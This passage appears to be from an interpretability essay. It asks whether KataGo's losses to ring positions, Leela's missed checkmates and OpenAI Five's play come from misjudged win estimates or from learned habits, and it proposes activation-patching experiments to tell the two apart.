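KataGo's defeats have two possible explanations. It may aim to win but misjudge the position, or it may have learned to pursue patterns that usually accompany winning, such as large connected groups, even when doing so loses the game.

The first explanation fits the program as a whole. The program's search looks for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and it was playing moves that it rated above 99%. It also plays better when more search improves the estimate. The second explanation fits the estimate itself, which apparently relies on signs of a safe group that fail for rings. The two explanations are compatible here because a program can seek wins using an estimate built from such patterns. They conflict when a network chooses moves directly, as OpenAI Five's does and as Leela's does without search.

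Correcting the network's judgement while leaving everything else alone could show whether its choice of moves depends on that judgement. Ordinary retraining changes both together, but patching, which copies activations from one position into another, might change the judgement alone. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one different stone breaks the ring, and found that the network's activations diverged sharply in a few places in one layer. Training on ring positions changed the same places. Researchers could copy those activations from the broken ring into the intact one. If KataGo's network then both lowered its estimate and proposed moves to rescue the group, its choice of moves would depend on its judgement of the danger. If the estimate fell but the moves stayed the same, the moves would look more like learned responses that don't depend on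 that judgement.

The closest existing evidence comes from positions where Leela drops a checkmate and plays a safe move instead. It favours habit as the explanation, at least in those positions. To rule out the more charitable explanation, that Leela is unsure of the checkmate, researchers would have to show that it still plays the safe move when its late layers represent the checkmate as certain.

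A similar test for OpenAI Five would shift its memory in the middle of a game it was winning, so that the win forecast fell from 95% to 20%. If the agent then began to avoid fights and gather resources, as it usually did when behind, that would show its play depended on something close to an estimate of who was winning. It would be hard to lower that estimate without also lowering the gold and towers the agent expected, since in training they nearly always fell together.
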